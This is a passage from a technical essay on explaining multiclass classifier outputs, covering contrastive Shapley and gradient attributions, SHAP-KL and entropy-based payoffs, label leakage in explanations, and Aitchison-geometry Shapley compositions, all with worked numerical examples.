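- Calibration: if something has no influence on the second statement, its contrast equals its score for the first.
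- Additivity: the contrast of zebra with tiger equals the contrast of zebra with horse plus that of horse with tiger.

If the contrast depends only on the two separate scores, subtraction is the only rule that satisfies these properties. The proof uses a third statement that nothing influences. By calibration, the contrast of the first statement with the third is the first score. By antisymmetry, the contrast of the third statement with the second is minus the second score. By additivity, the contrast of the first statement with the second is the sum of these, the first score minus the second. Additivity also saves work, because with 1,000 classes the 999 contrasts between neighbours on a list determine the contrasts for all 499,500 pairs.

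Franceschi and colleagues nevertheless write that there is "no obvious way" to use standard Shapley values to name the feature most responsible for a model's choice of one class rather than another. This is too strong as a general claim. In the example above, X is the feature most responsible for C rather than A, by 0.7 to 0.1. Their own results also lead to the subtraction formula, because they prove that their distributional value averages to the list of per-class Shapley values.

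They also cite the Iris dataset, where standard Shapley values can make a single feature the most important for all three species. They think this conflicts with the fact that some classes must lose what others gain. But the two are consistent if "most important" refers to the size of a score and not its sign. A feature with scores (+0.4, −0.2, −0.2) outranks one with (+0.1, −0.05, −0.05) for every species, and each feature's scores still sum to zero.

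The objection is much stronger when the contrast is used to work out where the probability went. A score of +0.6 for C over A does not even imply that C gained. If a feature changes the output from (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) to (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), the contrast is also +0.6, although C stays the same and B gains everything that A loses. The full list of class scores, (−0.6, +0.6, 0), shows that the probability went to B.

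The list of class scores does not show which classes the labels moved between. Suppose that 100 labels drawn from the first vector of the running example give 50 As, 30 Bs and 20 Cs, and that adding the feature gives 20 As, 30 Bs and 50 Cs. Thirty labels may have changed directly from A to C while every B stayed a B, or 30 may have changed from A to B while all 30 original Bs changed to C. Both accounts, and many in between, produce the class scores (−0.3, 0, +0.3) and the contrast +0.6. Yin and colleagues exclude such differences from the start by assuming that a contrast depends only on the two separate scores. Choosing between the accounts requires a switching probability for each pair of classes, and whether the model determines these probabilities is a separate question.

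### Contrasts between logits

A contrast can also use the difference between two logits. This avoids the problem with single logits because a shift common to both cancels. The difference $z_C - z_A$ equals $\log(p_C/p_A)$, which the probability vector determines. In the running example, it rises by 1.83. *TRACE* (2026) computes Shapley values for the difference between a positive and a negative logit in models that answer questions about sound recordings. When the correct answer was "no", evidence from the relevant sound should have lowered the difference, but its net score was slightly positive (+0.019), and only two of the five models had the expected sign. A contrast can thus show that evidence pushes a model toward the wrong answer, even when the model answers correctly.

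Contrasts between logits and contrasts between probabilities can disagree, because a logit contrast ignores all other classes. Suppose a feature changes the probabilities of classes A, B and C from (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) to (0.02, 0.9, 0.08). C remains four times as probable as A, so the logit contrast between them is zero. The difference in their probabilities falls from 0.3 to 0.06, so the probability contrast is −0.24. The logit contrast is useful for finding which of two diagnoses the evidence favours, while the probability contrast also reflects that both have become less likely.

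### Contrasts from gradients

For gradient methods, the softmax already contains a contrast. For a class $t$, dividing the gradient of $p_t$ by $p_t$ gives the gradient of the log-probability, which can be written as

$$\nabla \log p_t = \nabla z_t - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k$$

The gradient of a class's log-probability is the gradient of its own logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the logits' gradients. Suppose the model's output for classes A, B and C is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and brightening one pixel raises their logits at rates of 3, 1 and 2. The weighted average is 2.2, so the log-probabilities change at rates of +0.8, −1.2 and −0.2. Brightening the pixel lowers C's probability even though it raises C's logit, because it raises A's logit faster. A heatmap of C's logit would still show the pixel as evidence for C.

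Researchers arrived at this formula in stages. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes credit for a class backwards through the network, one layer at a time. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) applied LRP to a photograph of a zebra and an elephant and got the same heatmap for both classes, with both animals highlighted. The paper's contrastive version of LRP subtracts the credit for other classes, and its heatmap for "zebra" highlighted only the zebra. The paper adds that these contrastive heatmaps always distinguish the classes but do not always make sense to a person.

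Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, let the user choose the alternative class. To explain why a network chose P rather than Q, they compute the loss with Q as the correct label and use its gradient in Grad-CAM. For a bird classified as a spoonbill, ordinary Grad-CAM highlighted the body, while the contrast with "flamingo" highlighted the neck. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient is $\sum_k p_k \nabla z_k - \nabla z_Q$, which is close to $\nabla z_P - \nabla z_Q$ when the network is nearly certain of P. Most contrasts add little, however. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, nearly all of the 999 alternatives in ImageNet produced a heatmap of the dog's face. An informative contrast required a similar breed, such as "boxer", for which the heatmap highlighted the snout.

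Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, compared three ways to subtract the other classes. Mean contrast, which they trace to Gu and colleagues, gives all the other classes equal weight. Max contrast subtracts only the strongest rival. Their own weighted contrast subtracts every other class $s$ in proportion to its probability:

$$\nabla z_t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s \nabla z_s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1-p_t}$$

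For the pixel above and class C, the choices lead to very different scores:

| Method | What it subtracts from C's gradient of 2 | Score for C |
|---|---|---|
| Logit alone | Nothing | +2 |
| Mean contrast | (3 + 1)/2 = 2 | 0 |
| Max contrast | 3, the gradient for A | −1 |
| Weighted contrast | 0.625 × 3 + 0.375 × 1 = 2.25 | −0.25 |

Multiplying the weighted contrast by $1-p_t$, which is 0.8 here, gives −0.2, the gradient of the log-probability. Wang and Wang could therefore use existing algorithms, starting the backward pass from the probability instead of the logit. This yields the weighted contrast, up to a factor that is the same for every pixel. For Grad-CAM, the user must also skip the final step that discards negative values, since these mark the regions that count against the class. Methods that add up gradients along a path are more complicated, because the weights $\alpha_s$ change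 from one point on the path to the next.

Wang and Wang found the other two schemes less informative on photographs of 200 bird species. With so many classes, the mean contrast hardly differed from ordinary Grad-CAM, because the other species' heatmaps largely cancelled out. The max contrast compared the two most probable species only with each other, so it produced exactly opposite heatmaps for them and left out the third most probable species.

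Wang and Wang then tested whether the heatmaps found regions that separate the two leading species. Before any blurring, the runner-up had on average 29 per cent of the two species' combined probability. When they blurred everything except the regions a heatmap marked as favouring the runner-up, its share rose to 41 per cent with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 78 per cent with the weighted contrast. Keeping only the regions that counted against the runner-up should have lowered its share. It fell to 14 per cent with the weighted contrast but rose to 42 per cent with ordinary Grad-CAM. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) obtained similar numbers in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. The test measures the balance between two classes, so it suits a method designed to explain that balance. Wang and Wang conclude that explanations of the logit are better at locating the object,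 and that the choice of explanation should depend on what the user wants to know.

### Ranking features by the sum of absolute scores

A list of scores for every feature does not say which feature matters most overall. The usual solution is to ignore the signs and add up the scores across classes:

$$\sum_{c} |\phi_i(p_c)|$$

In the example with two features, X gets 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.8 and Y gets 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2. Franceschi and colleagues object that this sum has neither a clear interpretation nor any known properties.

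The sum of absolute scores has a clear meaning when there is only one coalition. Half of it is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one vector into the other, which is 0.3 in the original running example. This meaning is lost once the scores are averaged over coalitions, because opposite changes can cancel. Y lowers the probability of C by 0.1 if it joins before X and raises it by 0.1 if it joins after, so its score for C is zero. Adding up the absolute changes for each order before averaging gives Y 0.3 instead of 0.2. The usual sum can never exceed the one computed this way, so it can understate but not overstate how much a feature moves the output. Taking absolute values also breaks efficiency and additivity, the axioms that justified the per-class scores.

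The ranking also depends on how fine-grained the classes are. Suppose one feature moves 0.2 of probability from "terrier" to "poodle" and another moves 0.15 from "terrier" to "cat". The absolute changes sum to 0.4 and 0.3, so the first feature ranks higher. If the developers had used a single class for dogs, the sums would be 0 and 0.3, and the second would rank higher. Any measure that treats all classes as equally different has this weakness.

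In *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values*, Lemaire and Clérot (2026) give another reason not to add up absolute scores: the sum discards the direction of the effect on each class. They study the naive Bayes classifier, which treats features as independent within each class, and use Shapley values to measure how similar two records are. With two classes, each feature makes a separate contribution to the log-odds, and its Shapley value is that contribution minus the feature's average contribution over the data. The average is the same for every record, so it cancels when one record's Shapley values are subtracted from another's. The distance between two records is therefore the same whether it is measured with Shapley values or with the original contributions.

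Lemaire and Clérot show that the result still holds with more classes if each feature keeps a separate score for each class, comparing that class with all the others together. It fails if one first adds up each feature's absolute scores across classes, as an earlier article on Shapley values for naive Bayes proposed. Suppose a feature has scores of (−1, 0, +1) for one patient and (+1, 0, −1) for another. Both sums are 2, so the patients look identical, although the feature points to opposite diagnoses. Comparing the scores class by class gives a distance of 4. This argument is about comparing records and does not by itself rule out using the sum as a rough ranking of features.

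*Shap-Select* (2024) ranks features by their strongest link to any single class. For each class, it fits a logistic regression that predicts the class from the features' Shapley values and gives each feature a $t$-value, which measures how clearly its coefficient differs from zero. It then takes each feature's largest signed $t$-value across the classes and discards the feature if that value is negative. Because a high value is more likely to occur by chance when there are many classes, the method multiplies the resulting significance level by the number of classes. A feature that matters a great deal for one rare class can therefore be kept even if it has almost no effect on the others.

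## Explaining how far the whole distribution moves

With a list of class scores, readers must decide which classes to look at. Another approach gives each feature one score for how much removing it changes the whole probability vector, whichever class gains. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, argue that such scores are also safer, because an explanation of one class can make that class look more likely than it is. Their method, SHAP-KL, measures the change in the distribution with the KL divergence.

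### Entropy and KL divergence

The entropy of a probability vector $p$ measures how uncertain it is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class is certain and largest when all classes are equally likely. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. In *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026) give the example of a fair coin, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats, and a coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time, which has an entropy of about 0.06 nats.

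The cross-entropy $H(p, q) = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k$ is the average loss from predicting $q$ when the labels follow $p$. Even a perfect prediction has an average loss of $H(p)$. The KL divergence is the extra loss from predicting $q$ instead of $p$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = H(p, q) - H(p) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two vectors are equal. In the running example, the divergence of the prediction with the feature from the one without it is

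$$0.2 \log\frac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.3 \log\frac{0.3}{0.3} + 0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.2} = -0.183 + 0 + 0.458 = 0.275 \text{ nats}$$

Swapping the two vectors gives the same result here only because they contain the same three numbers in a different order. In general the order matters. The divergence of (0.5, 0.5) from (0.9, 0.1) is 0.511, while that of (0.9, 0.1) from (0.5, 0.5) is 0.368. The divergence is also infinite if $q$ gives zero probability to a class and $p$ does not. For these reasons, *IHDec* (2026), which measures how parts of a prompt influence a language model, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative that is always finite.

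### Minus the divergence as a payoff

Let $p(N)$ be the prediction with every feature in place and $p(S)$ the prediction with only the features in $S$. SHAP-KL uses the payoff

$$v(S) = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(N) \,\|\, p(S)\bigr)$$

A coalition has a high payoff if its features alone nearly reproduce the full prediction. The highest possible payoff is zero, which the complete set of features always reaches. The empty coalition's payoff is minus the divergence of the full prediction from the baseline, the prediction with no features. By efficiency, the Shapley values therefore sum to

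$$v(N) - v(\varnothing) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(N) \,\|\, p(\varnothing)\bigr)$$

Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, prove this result and derive a simple form for the marginal contributions. When feature $i$ joins $S$, the terms in $\log p_k(N)$ cancel, which leaves

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = \sum_k p_k(N)\,\bigl[\log p_k(S \cup \{i\}) - \log p_k(S)\bigr]$$

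Each bracket is how much the log-likelihood would change if $k$ were the true label. The payoff averages these changes, weighted by the model's final probabilities, so we can compute it without knowing the true label. In the running example, the changes are −0.916 for A and +0.916 for C. Weighting them by 0.2 and 0.5 and adding gives 0.275, as before.

The example with two features, X and Y, shows what the sign of a score means.

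| Features in place | Prediction (A, B, C) | Divergence of the full prediction from it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.498 |
| X only | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.040 |
| Y only | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.783 |
| Both | (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | 0 |

Adding X first reduces the divergence by 0.458, and adding it second reduces it by 0.783, so X's Shapley value is 0.621. Adding Y first increases the divergence by 0.285, and adding it second reduces it by 0.040, so Y's Shapley value is −0.122. Together the two values give 0.498, the divergence of the full prediction from the baseline.

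On its own, Y raises the probability of B, which moves the prediction further from the final one. Y's negative score reflects this movement and does not mean that Y counts against any particular class. The score measures progress towards the final prediction, not the size of a feature's effect. Watson and colleagues give an example in which a feature has a large effect but makes no progress. The final probability of a label is 0.5 and the baseline is 0.4. Adding one feature to the baseline raises the probability to 0.6, which is as far from 0.5 as 0.4 is, so the feature's contribution at that step is zero. They prove that such exact cancellation almost never happens, but warn that near-cancellation may be common in finite samples.

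### How an explanation can leak a class

The case for the KL payoff rests partly on a criticism of per-class attribution. Jethani and colleagues call a method class-dependent if its scores for an input change with the class the user asks about. SHAP, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients are all class-dependent. A class-independent method gives one set of scores per input. The criticism applies when a reader sees only the features with the highest scores, such as the top 10 per cent of words in a medical note.

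Jethani and colleagues illustrate the first of three lemmas with an invented case. A model predicts from a patient's discharge summary that the patient has a 55 per cent chance of returning to hospital within 30 days. The summary includes the phrase "denies chest pain". The word "denies" lowers the predicted chance of readmission, so an explanation of the class "readmitted" gives it a low score and leaves it out. The remaining words suggest a patient with chest pain, who might appear to have an 80 per cent chance of readmission.

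Lemma 1 states that a class-dependent method with access to the true label can select features that predict that label better, on average, than the complete input does. This is called label leakage. In the proof, one feature $x_1$ is a random number between 0 and 1, a second feature is always ½, and the label is 1 with probability $(x_1 + ½)/2$. The method shows $x_1$ when $x_1$ favours the true label and shows the uninformative constant otherwise.

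If $x_1$ is 0.2, the label is 1 with probability 0.35. When the label is 1, the reader sees only the constant and gives that label a probability of 0.5. When the label is 0, the reader sees $x_1$ and gives that label its correct probability of 0.65. The reader therefore never gives the true label less than its correct probability, and sometimes gives it more. Averaged over all inputs, the log-likelihood of the true label rises from −0.650 to −0.550, although the reader has seen less of the input.

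By Lemma 2, no class-independent method can leak the true label on average. Such a method computes its selection from the input alone, and by the data processing inequality, a general result in information theory, processing the input cannot add information about the label. The lemma also covers the common practice of using SHAP to explain whichever class the model predicts, because the predicted class depends only on the input and the explanation is therefore class-independent.

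For some inputs, the features selected to explain the predicted class still make that class look more likely than the complete input does (Lemma 3). The proof uses two features that can each be 0 or 1, and a model that always predicts the first of three classes. The explanation shows the first feature if it is 1 and the second feature otherwise. The last column of the table adds the result of showing whichever single feature gives the smallest KL divergence from the full prediction.

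| Features | Share of inputs | Probability of the predicted class from both features | From the feature shown | From the feature with the smallest divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 40% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| (1, 0) | 40% | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| (0, 1) | 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0, 0) | 10% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The explanation of the predicted class overstates that class's probability for half of the inputs, while choosing by divergence never overstates it here. Jethani and colleagues describe a clinician at the start of a shift who has time to read only the highlighted parts of a patient's notes. If the model's predicted risk of death is 52 per cent and the highlights explain only that outcome, the clinician may miss evidence for survival that could also affect the patient's care.

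Lemmas 1 and 3 show that leakage is possible, but experiments are needed to measure how often it happens. Jethani and colleagues report signs of it in clinical data. Leakage also depends on how users display the scores, since it arises when they keep the highest scores and drop the negative ones. In a chart that shows both positive and negative scores, "denies" would appear as strong evidence against readmission. Ranking the words by the absolute size of their scores would also keep the word.

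### Explanations that preserve the distribution

Jethani and colleagues recommend what they call distribution-aware methods. These methods are class-independent, base their scores on the divergence between the predictions from the full input and an altered input, and favour features that keep this divergence small. For the discharge summary, such a method should select words for and against readmission in a proportion that keeps the probability near 55 per cent.

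The method favours selections whose predictions are close to the full prediction, but this does not guarantee that every explanation is accurate. If the full prediction is 55 per cent and the only available selections give 70 per cent and 20 per cent, the divergences are 0.050 and 0.297. The method picks the first, which still exaggerates the risk.

A distribution-aware method can also mislead through its choice of features. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, say that an explanation encodes the label when the choice of features carries information about the label beyond the values shown. In their example, a method shows a patient's height if pneumonia is likely and the patient's hair colour if a cold is likely. Neither feature is related to the diagnosis, but anyone who knows the rule can infer the diagnosis from which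 feature is shown. Unlike label leakage, encoding does not require access to the true label, so Lemma 2 does not exclude it.

Minimising the divergence can even favour encoding when the explanation has to be short. Puli and colleagues consider three fair coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $c$ is 1, the label matches $a$ nine times in ten, and if $c$ is 0, it matches $b$ nine times in ten. Suppose an explanation may show only one flip. Showing whichever of $a$ and $b$ the label depends on gives the matching label a probability of 0.7, a divergence of 0.116 from the full prediction of 0.9. Always showing $c$ gives that label a probability of 0.5, a divergence of 0.368. The first explanation has the smaller divergence even though it hides $c$, which determined which flip to show.

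REAL-X, a distribution-aware method that trains a network to select features, left out a feature that determined which other feature mattered in an experiment by Puli and colleagues. They built images from four patches, in which a colour on the left determined whether the upper or the lower animal on the right set the label. When REAL-X had to choose one patch, it chose the relevant animal and left out the colour in every image. The one-patch limit ruled out a complete explanation, so the result mainly counts against very short explanations. It also shows that keeping the predicted distribution close to the original is not enough to reveal everything the selection depends on.

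### How SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL work

SHAP-KL needs predictions from incomplete inputs, which it gets from a second model called a surrogate. The surrogate trains on inputs in which a special mask value replaces a random subset of the features, and it learns to predict the label distribution from the rest. A perfectly trained surrogate would output the label distribution given only the visible features, which amounts to conditional replacement of the hidden ones.

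Both vectors in the payoff come from the surrogate, so the scores describe the surrogate rather than the original classifier. In Jethani and colleagues' clinical tests, the two models separated the classes about equally well, which is reassuring, but equally accurate models can still output different probability vectors.

For each input, SHAP-KL samples coalitions and computes the payoff of each one. It then looks for scores $\phi_i$ such that adding up the scores of a coalition's members comes as close as possible to the coalition's payoff:

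$$\min_\phi \; \sum_S w(S) \Bigl( v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i \Bigr)^2, \qquad w(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

The sum covers every coalition except the empty and complete ones, and the scores must add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. With these weights, the solution is exactly the Shapley values. KernelSHAP uses the same technique for the probability of one class.

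With two features, the sum includes only the coalitions X alone and Y alone, with equal weight. Their payoffs relative to the empty coalition are 0.458 and −0.285, which add up to 0.173. The scores have to add up to 0.498, which is 0.325 more. Adding half of this difference to each payoff minimizes the total squared error. The resulting scores are 0.621 for X and −0.122 for Y, the same values as averaging over both orders.

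Solving this problem separately for every input is slow. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains a network to output Shapley values directly. Training minimises the same squared error, averaged over many inputs, so nobody has to compute the correct Shapley values first. If the network's scores do not add up to the required total, the method divides the difference equally among the features. On three tabular datasets, KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model runs to match the network's accuracy on a single input.

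FastSHAP-KL is FastSHAP with the KL payoff. Its network outputs one score per feature instead of one per feature and class. SHAP-KL took about 106 hours to explain predictions for 2,500 photographs of retinas, while FastSHAP-KL took half a minute, after about 49 hours of training.

### Payoffs based on entropy

Watson and colleagues place the KL payoff in a family of payoffs from information theory, each of which answers a different question.

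| Payoff of coalition $S$ | Question about a feature | Scores sum to |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the KL divergence, $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(N) \Vert p(S))$ | How much closer does it bring the prediction to the final one? | Divergence of the full prediction from the baseline |
| Minus the cross-entropy, $-H(p(N), p(S))$ | The same | The same |
| Entropy, $H(p(S))$ | How much more uncertain does it make the prediction? | Entropy of the full prediction minus that of the baseline |
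| Average entropy of the complete predictions consistent with $S$ | How much does it make this prediction more uncertain than usual? | Entropy of the full prediction minus the average over all inputs |

The first two payoffs differ only by the entropy of the full prediction. This entropy is the same for every coalition, so it cancels out of every marginal contribution, and the two payoffs give identical Shapley values.

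Cross-entropy and entropy both average the loss $-\log p_k(S)$ over the classes, but cross-entropy weights it by the final probabilities $p_k(N)$, while entropy uses the coalition's own probabilities $p_k(S)$. In the running example, the vectors (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) both have an entropy of 1.030 nats, so the feature's contribution to entropy is zero, although the most probable class changes from A to C. The KL payoff gives the same feature 0.275. An entropy score of zero therefore means that the prediction is as uncertain as before, but the class probabilities may still have changed.

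The entropy payoffs are useful when the user wants to explain uncertainty. Watson and colleagues describe a case in which one feature sets the average of an outcome and another sets its spread. Standard Shapley values give all the credit to the first, although the second determines how much to trust the prediction. Learning a feature's value can also increase uncertainty. If a label has a probability of 0.7 overall and 0.5 for patients with a particular test result, that result makes the prediction less certain.

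The last payoff in the table is easier to compute than plain entropy because it needs only the model's outputs for complete inputs. Watson and colleagues use it in their experiments, and Koenen and colleagues choose it for the same reason. But its scores can differ greatly from those of plain entropy. Suppose a single feature determines whether the class is A or B, and the two classes are equally common. Without the feature, the prediction is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.693. Adding the feature reduces the entropy to zero. The last payoff instead averages the entropy of the complete predictions. These are all certain, so the average is zero with or without the feature, and the feature gets a score of zero.

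Watson and colleagues tested this payoff on images of easily confused handwritten digits. The upper loop of a 9 reduced the model's uncertainty about whether the digit was a 4 or a 9, while the odd angle and small lower loop of an 8 increased its uncertainty between 3 and 8. In another experiment, they added noise to one feature in each of four datasets, and the noisy feature received unusually large positive or negative scores. They also found that uncertainty scores were closely related to ordinary scores for the true class when there were two possible digits, but the relationship was harder to see with all ten. With two classes, one probability determines the entropy, whereas with ten, the entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided.

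### The missing direction

Suppose the baseline gives classes A, B and C equal probability. One feature changes the prediction to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) for one input and to (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) for another. The KL payoff for the feature is 0.148 in both cases, and the entropy falls by 0.148 in both, although the feature favours A in the first case and B in the second. Such scores measure the strength of an effect but not its direction. Noé and colleagues raise this objection to earlier work by Utkin and colleagues, who also scored features by the distance between predicted distributions.

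Because the score does not record direction, an ensemble's score cannot be predicted from the scores of its members. Suppose that the two changes come from two classifiers with the same input, and that a third classifier averages their outputs. The average moves from equal probabilities to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which gives the feature a score of only 0.044, compared with 0.148 for each of the two classifiers. The lower score is correct, because the two effects partly cancel and the feature matters much less to the average classifier. Per-class scores for probabilities do not have this problem, since the average classifier's scores are the averages of the two lists.

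A divergence also does not show directly whether the most probable class has changed. *ProvenAI* (2026), which removes pieces of context from a language model's input, gives an example in which the divergence is about 0.092 and the top answer stays the same. The paper also proves that, for confident predictions, a small enough divergence rules out a change in the top class. If the top class has a probability of at least $1 - \varepsilon$ and loses its lead when a piece is removed, its probability must fall to ½ or less, a drop of at least $½ - \varepsilon$. Pinsker's inequality then implies a divergence of at least $2(½ - \varepsilon)^2$. For a prediction that is at least 90 per cent certain, any removal with a divergence below 0.32 therefore leaves the top class in place. This bound applies to a single removal and not to a Shapley value, which averages over many coalitions.

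Koenen and colleagues list SHAP-KL among the methods that reduce a predictive distribution to one number. It compares the two full probability vectors, so it detects a change in any class, unlike methods that keep only one class. But the result is a single number per coalition, which does not show which classes gained or lost probability.

Defenders of distribution-aware methods can reply that readers can use the KL score to select the features worth attention, then look up each feature's direction in the per-class scores. Jethani and colleagues themselves say that class-dependent methods remain useful for finding the features that raise or lower the probability of a particular class. For example, a chemist who wants to know which parts of a molecule make it more likely to stop bacteria from growing can explain the same class for every molecule.

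This reply means accepting that the KL score does not fully explain the probability vector, and losing some of the simplicity that made a single score attractive. Jethani and colleagues argue that class-dependent methods place a heavy and perhaps unrealistic burden on readers, who would have to study the explanation of every class to avoid being misled. Looking up the direction brings back part of that burden, but only for the features the KL score has selected.

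The concession goes further if the class scores explain log-probabilities. The weights $p_k(N)$ in the marginal contribution are the same for every coalition, so by additivity

$$\phi_i(\mathrm{KL}) = \sum_k p_k(N)\, \phi_i(\log p_k)$$

In the example with two features, X's Shapley values for the log-probabilities of A, B and C are −1.151, −0.255 and +1.354. Weighting them by the final probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 gives 0.621, X's score under the KL payoff. Anyone with the per-class scores and the final prediction can compute the KL score, but the KL score alone doesn't show whether X moved the prediction towards A or towards B. The KL score is a principled summary of the class scores, with a clearer meaning than the sum of their absolute values.

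## Explaining the direction in which the distribution moves

A divergence measures how far a feature moves the prediction, but not which classes the feature makes more likely. Noé and colleagues keep both by recording the factor by which the feature multiplies each class's probability. In the running example, these factors are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for A, 0.3/0.3 = 1 for B and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for C. Dividing them by their sum, 3.9, gives a probability vector of about (0.103, 0.256, 0.641), which is the feature's contribution. Adding this contribution to the earlier prediction (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) means multiplying the two vectors class by class and dividing by the sum of the products. The result is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the prediction with the feature.

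In statistics, a "composition" is a list of positive parts of a whole, such as the proportions of minerals in a rock. A Shapley composition is a feature's contribution in this multiplicative form, averaged over all orders in which features can be added.

### Why ratios

Converting the amounts of minerals in a rock from grams to per cent changes the numbers but not the ratios between them. The statistician John Aitchison built a geometry for such data in the 1980s. Noé and colleagues apply it to classifiers because they hold that the relative values of the probabilities matter, not their absolute values.

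Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change probabilities, gives a more specific reason. Suppose a patient has disease A, B or C with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and a test result occurs in 8 per cent of patients with A, 20 per cent of those with B and 50 per cent of those with C. Multiplying the probabilities by these percentages and renormalising gives (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). If the result were half as common in all three groups, the update would be the same, so only the ratios between the percentages matter. With two hypotheses, taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum of the prior log-odds and the weight of evidence. The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought that this additive form did not extend to more hypotheses. Noé, Nautsch and colleagues (2025) agree only if the log-ratios are treated one at a time. In *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood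 Aitchison simplex*, they recover the sum by treating the log-ratios together as a vector.

Someone who began with equal probabilities would therefore hold the probabilities (0.103, 0.256, 0.641) after the same update. This is an analogy, because a Shapley composition describes how a model behaves, and the model may give the evidence the wrong weight.

For a classifier, the principle that only ratios carry information is a modelling choice. Yamada, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex*, write that Aitchison's geometry is not a modelling choice, because no other structure respects that principle. But the expected loss of a decision depends on the probabilities themselves, and doubling a probability from 0.001 to 0.002 rarely matters as much as doubling it from 0.4 to 0.8. Some statisticians also dispute the principles behind log-ratio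 methods, one of which is that conclusions about some parts of a whole should not depend on the others. *A Jensen-Shannon divergence based k-NN algorithm for missing value imputation* (2026) quotes an objection by Scealy and Welsh that log-ratio methods do not satisfy this principle themselves. The ratio of C to A satisfies it, but a score that compares C with the average of all classes does not, because dropping B changes the average.

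### Adding and measuring on the simplex

Let $\mathcal{C}$ stand for dividing a list of positive numbers by its sum. Aitchison's versions of addition and scaling are

$$x \oplus y = \mathcal{C}(x_1 y_1, \dots, x_D y_D), \qquad \alpha \odot x = \mathcal{C}(x_1^{\alpha}, \dots, x_D^{\alpha})$$

Both results are always on the simplex. The vector of equal probabilities plays the part of zero, since multiplying by it changes nothing. Subtraction, written $\ominus$, divides class by class and renormalises. Lengths and angles come from an inner product, which takes each pair of classes once:

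$$\langle x, y \rangle_{\mathcal{A}} = \frac{1}{D} \sum_{i<j} (\log x_i - \log x_j)(\log y_i - \log y_j)$$

The norm, or length, of $x$ is the square root of $\langle x, x \rangle_{\mathcal{A}}$. For the feature in the running example, the log-ratios are −0.916 for A to B, −0.916 for B to C and −1.833 for A to C. Their squares sum to 5.037. Dividing by the number of classes gives 5.037/3 = 1.679, so the norm is $\sqrt{1.679} = 1.296$.

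With three classes, two coordinates turn the simplex into an ordinary plane:

$$\tilde p_1 = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2} \log\frac{p_A}{p_B}, \qquad \tilde p_2 = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}}\, \log\frac{\sqrt{p_A p_B}}{p_C}$$

The first compares A with B. The second compares the geometric mean of A and B with C.

| | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Without the feature | 0.361 | 0.540 |
| With the feature | −0.287 | −0.583 |
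| Change | −0.648 | −1.122 |

The change is an arrow in the plane with length $\sqrt{0.648^2 + 1.122^2} = 1.296$, the same as the norm. Multiplying and renormalising on the simplex corresponds to adding arrows in the plane, so contributions can be drawn end to end.

### The Shapley composition and its theorem

The payoff of a coalition $S$ is the average prediction given the features in $S$, minus the average prediction with no features, with $\ominus$ as the subtraction:

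$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}^{\mathcal{A}}[f(X) \mid x_S] \ominus \mathbb{E}^{\mathcal{A}}[f(X)]$$

The superscript means that the average uses the log-ratio coordinates, so one very confident output can dominate the baseline. If two replacement records lead to the outputs (0.999, 0.001) and (0.5, 0.5), the ordinary average of the probabilities is about (0.75, 0.25), but the log-ratio average is about (0.97, 0.03).

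The rest of the calculation follows Shapley's formula, with multiplication in place of addition. The table applies it to the example with features X and Y, taking the four predictions as given.

| | Factors if it joins first (A, B, C) | Factors if it joins second | Shapley composition | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (0.40, 1.00, 2.50) | (0.25, 0.60, 6.00) | (0.064, 0.156, 0.780) | 1.80 |
| Y | (0.80, 1.67, 0.50) | (0.50, 1.00, 1.20) | (0.234, 0.478, 0.287) | 0.52 |

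Each composition is the geometric mean of the two sets of factors, renormalised. Multiplying the starting prediction by both compositions gives (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the prediction with both features. Y's score under the KL payoff was −0.122, which was not specific to any class. Y's composition shows that Y mainly favours B over A.

Noé and colleagues state that the Shapley composition is the only quantity with three properties:

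- Linearity: the composition for the model $\alpha \odot f \oplus \beta \odot g$ is the same combination of the compositions for $f$ and $g$.
- Symmetry: two features that contribute the same to every coalition get the same composition.
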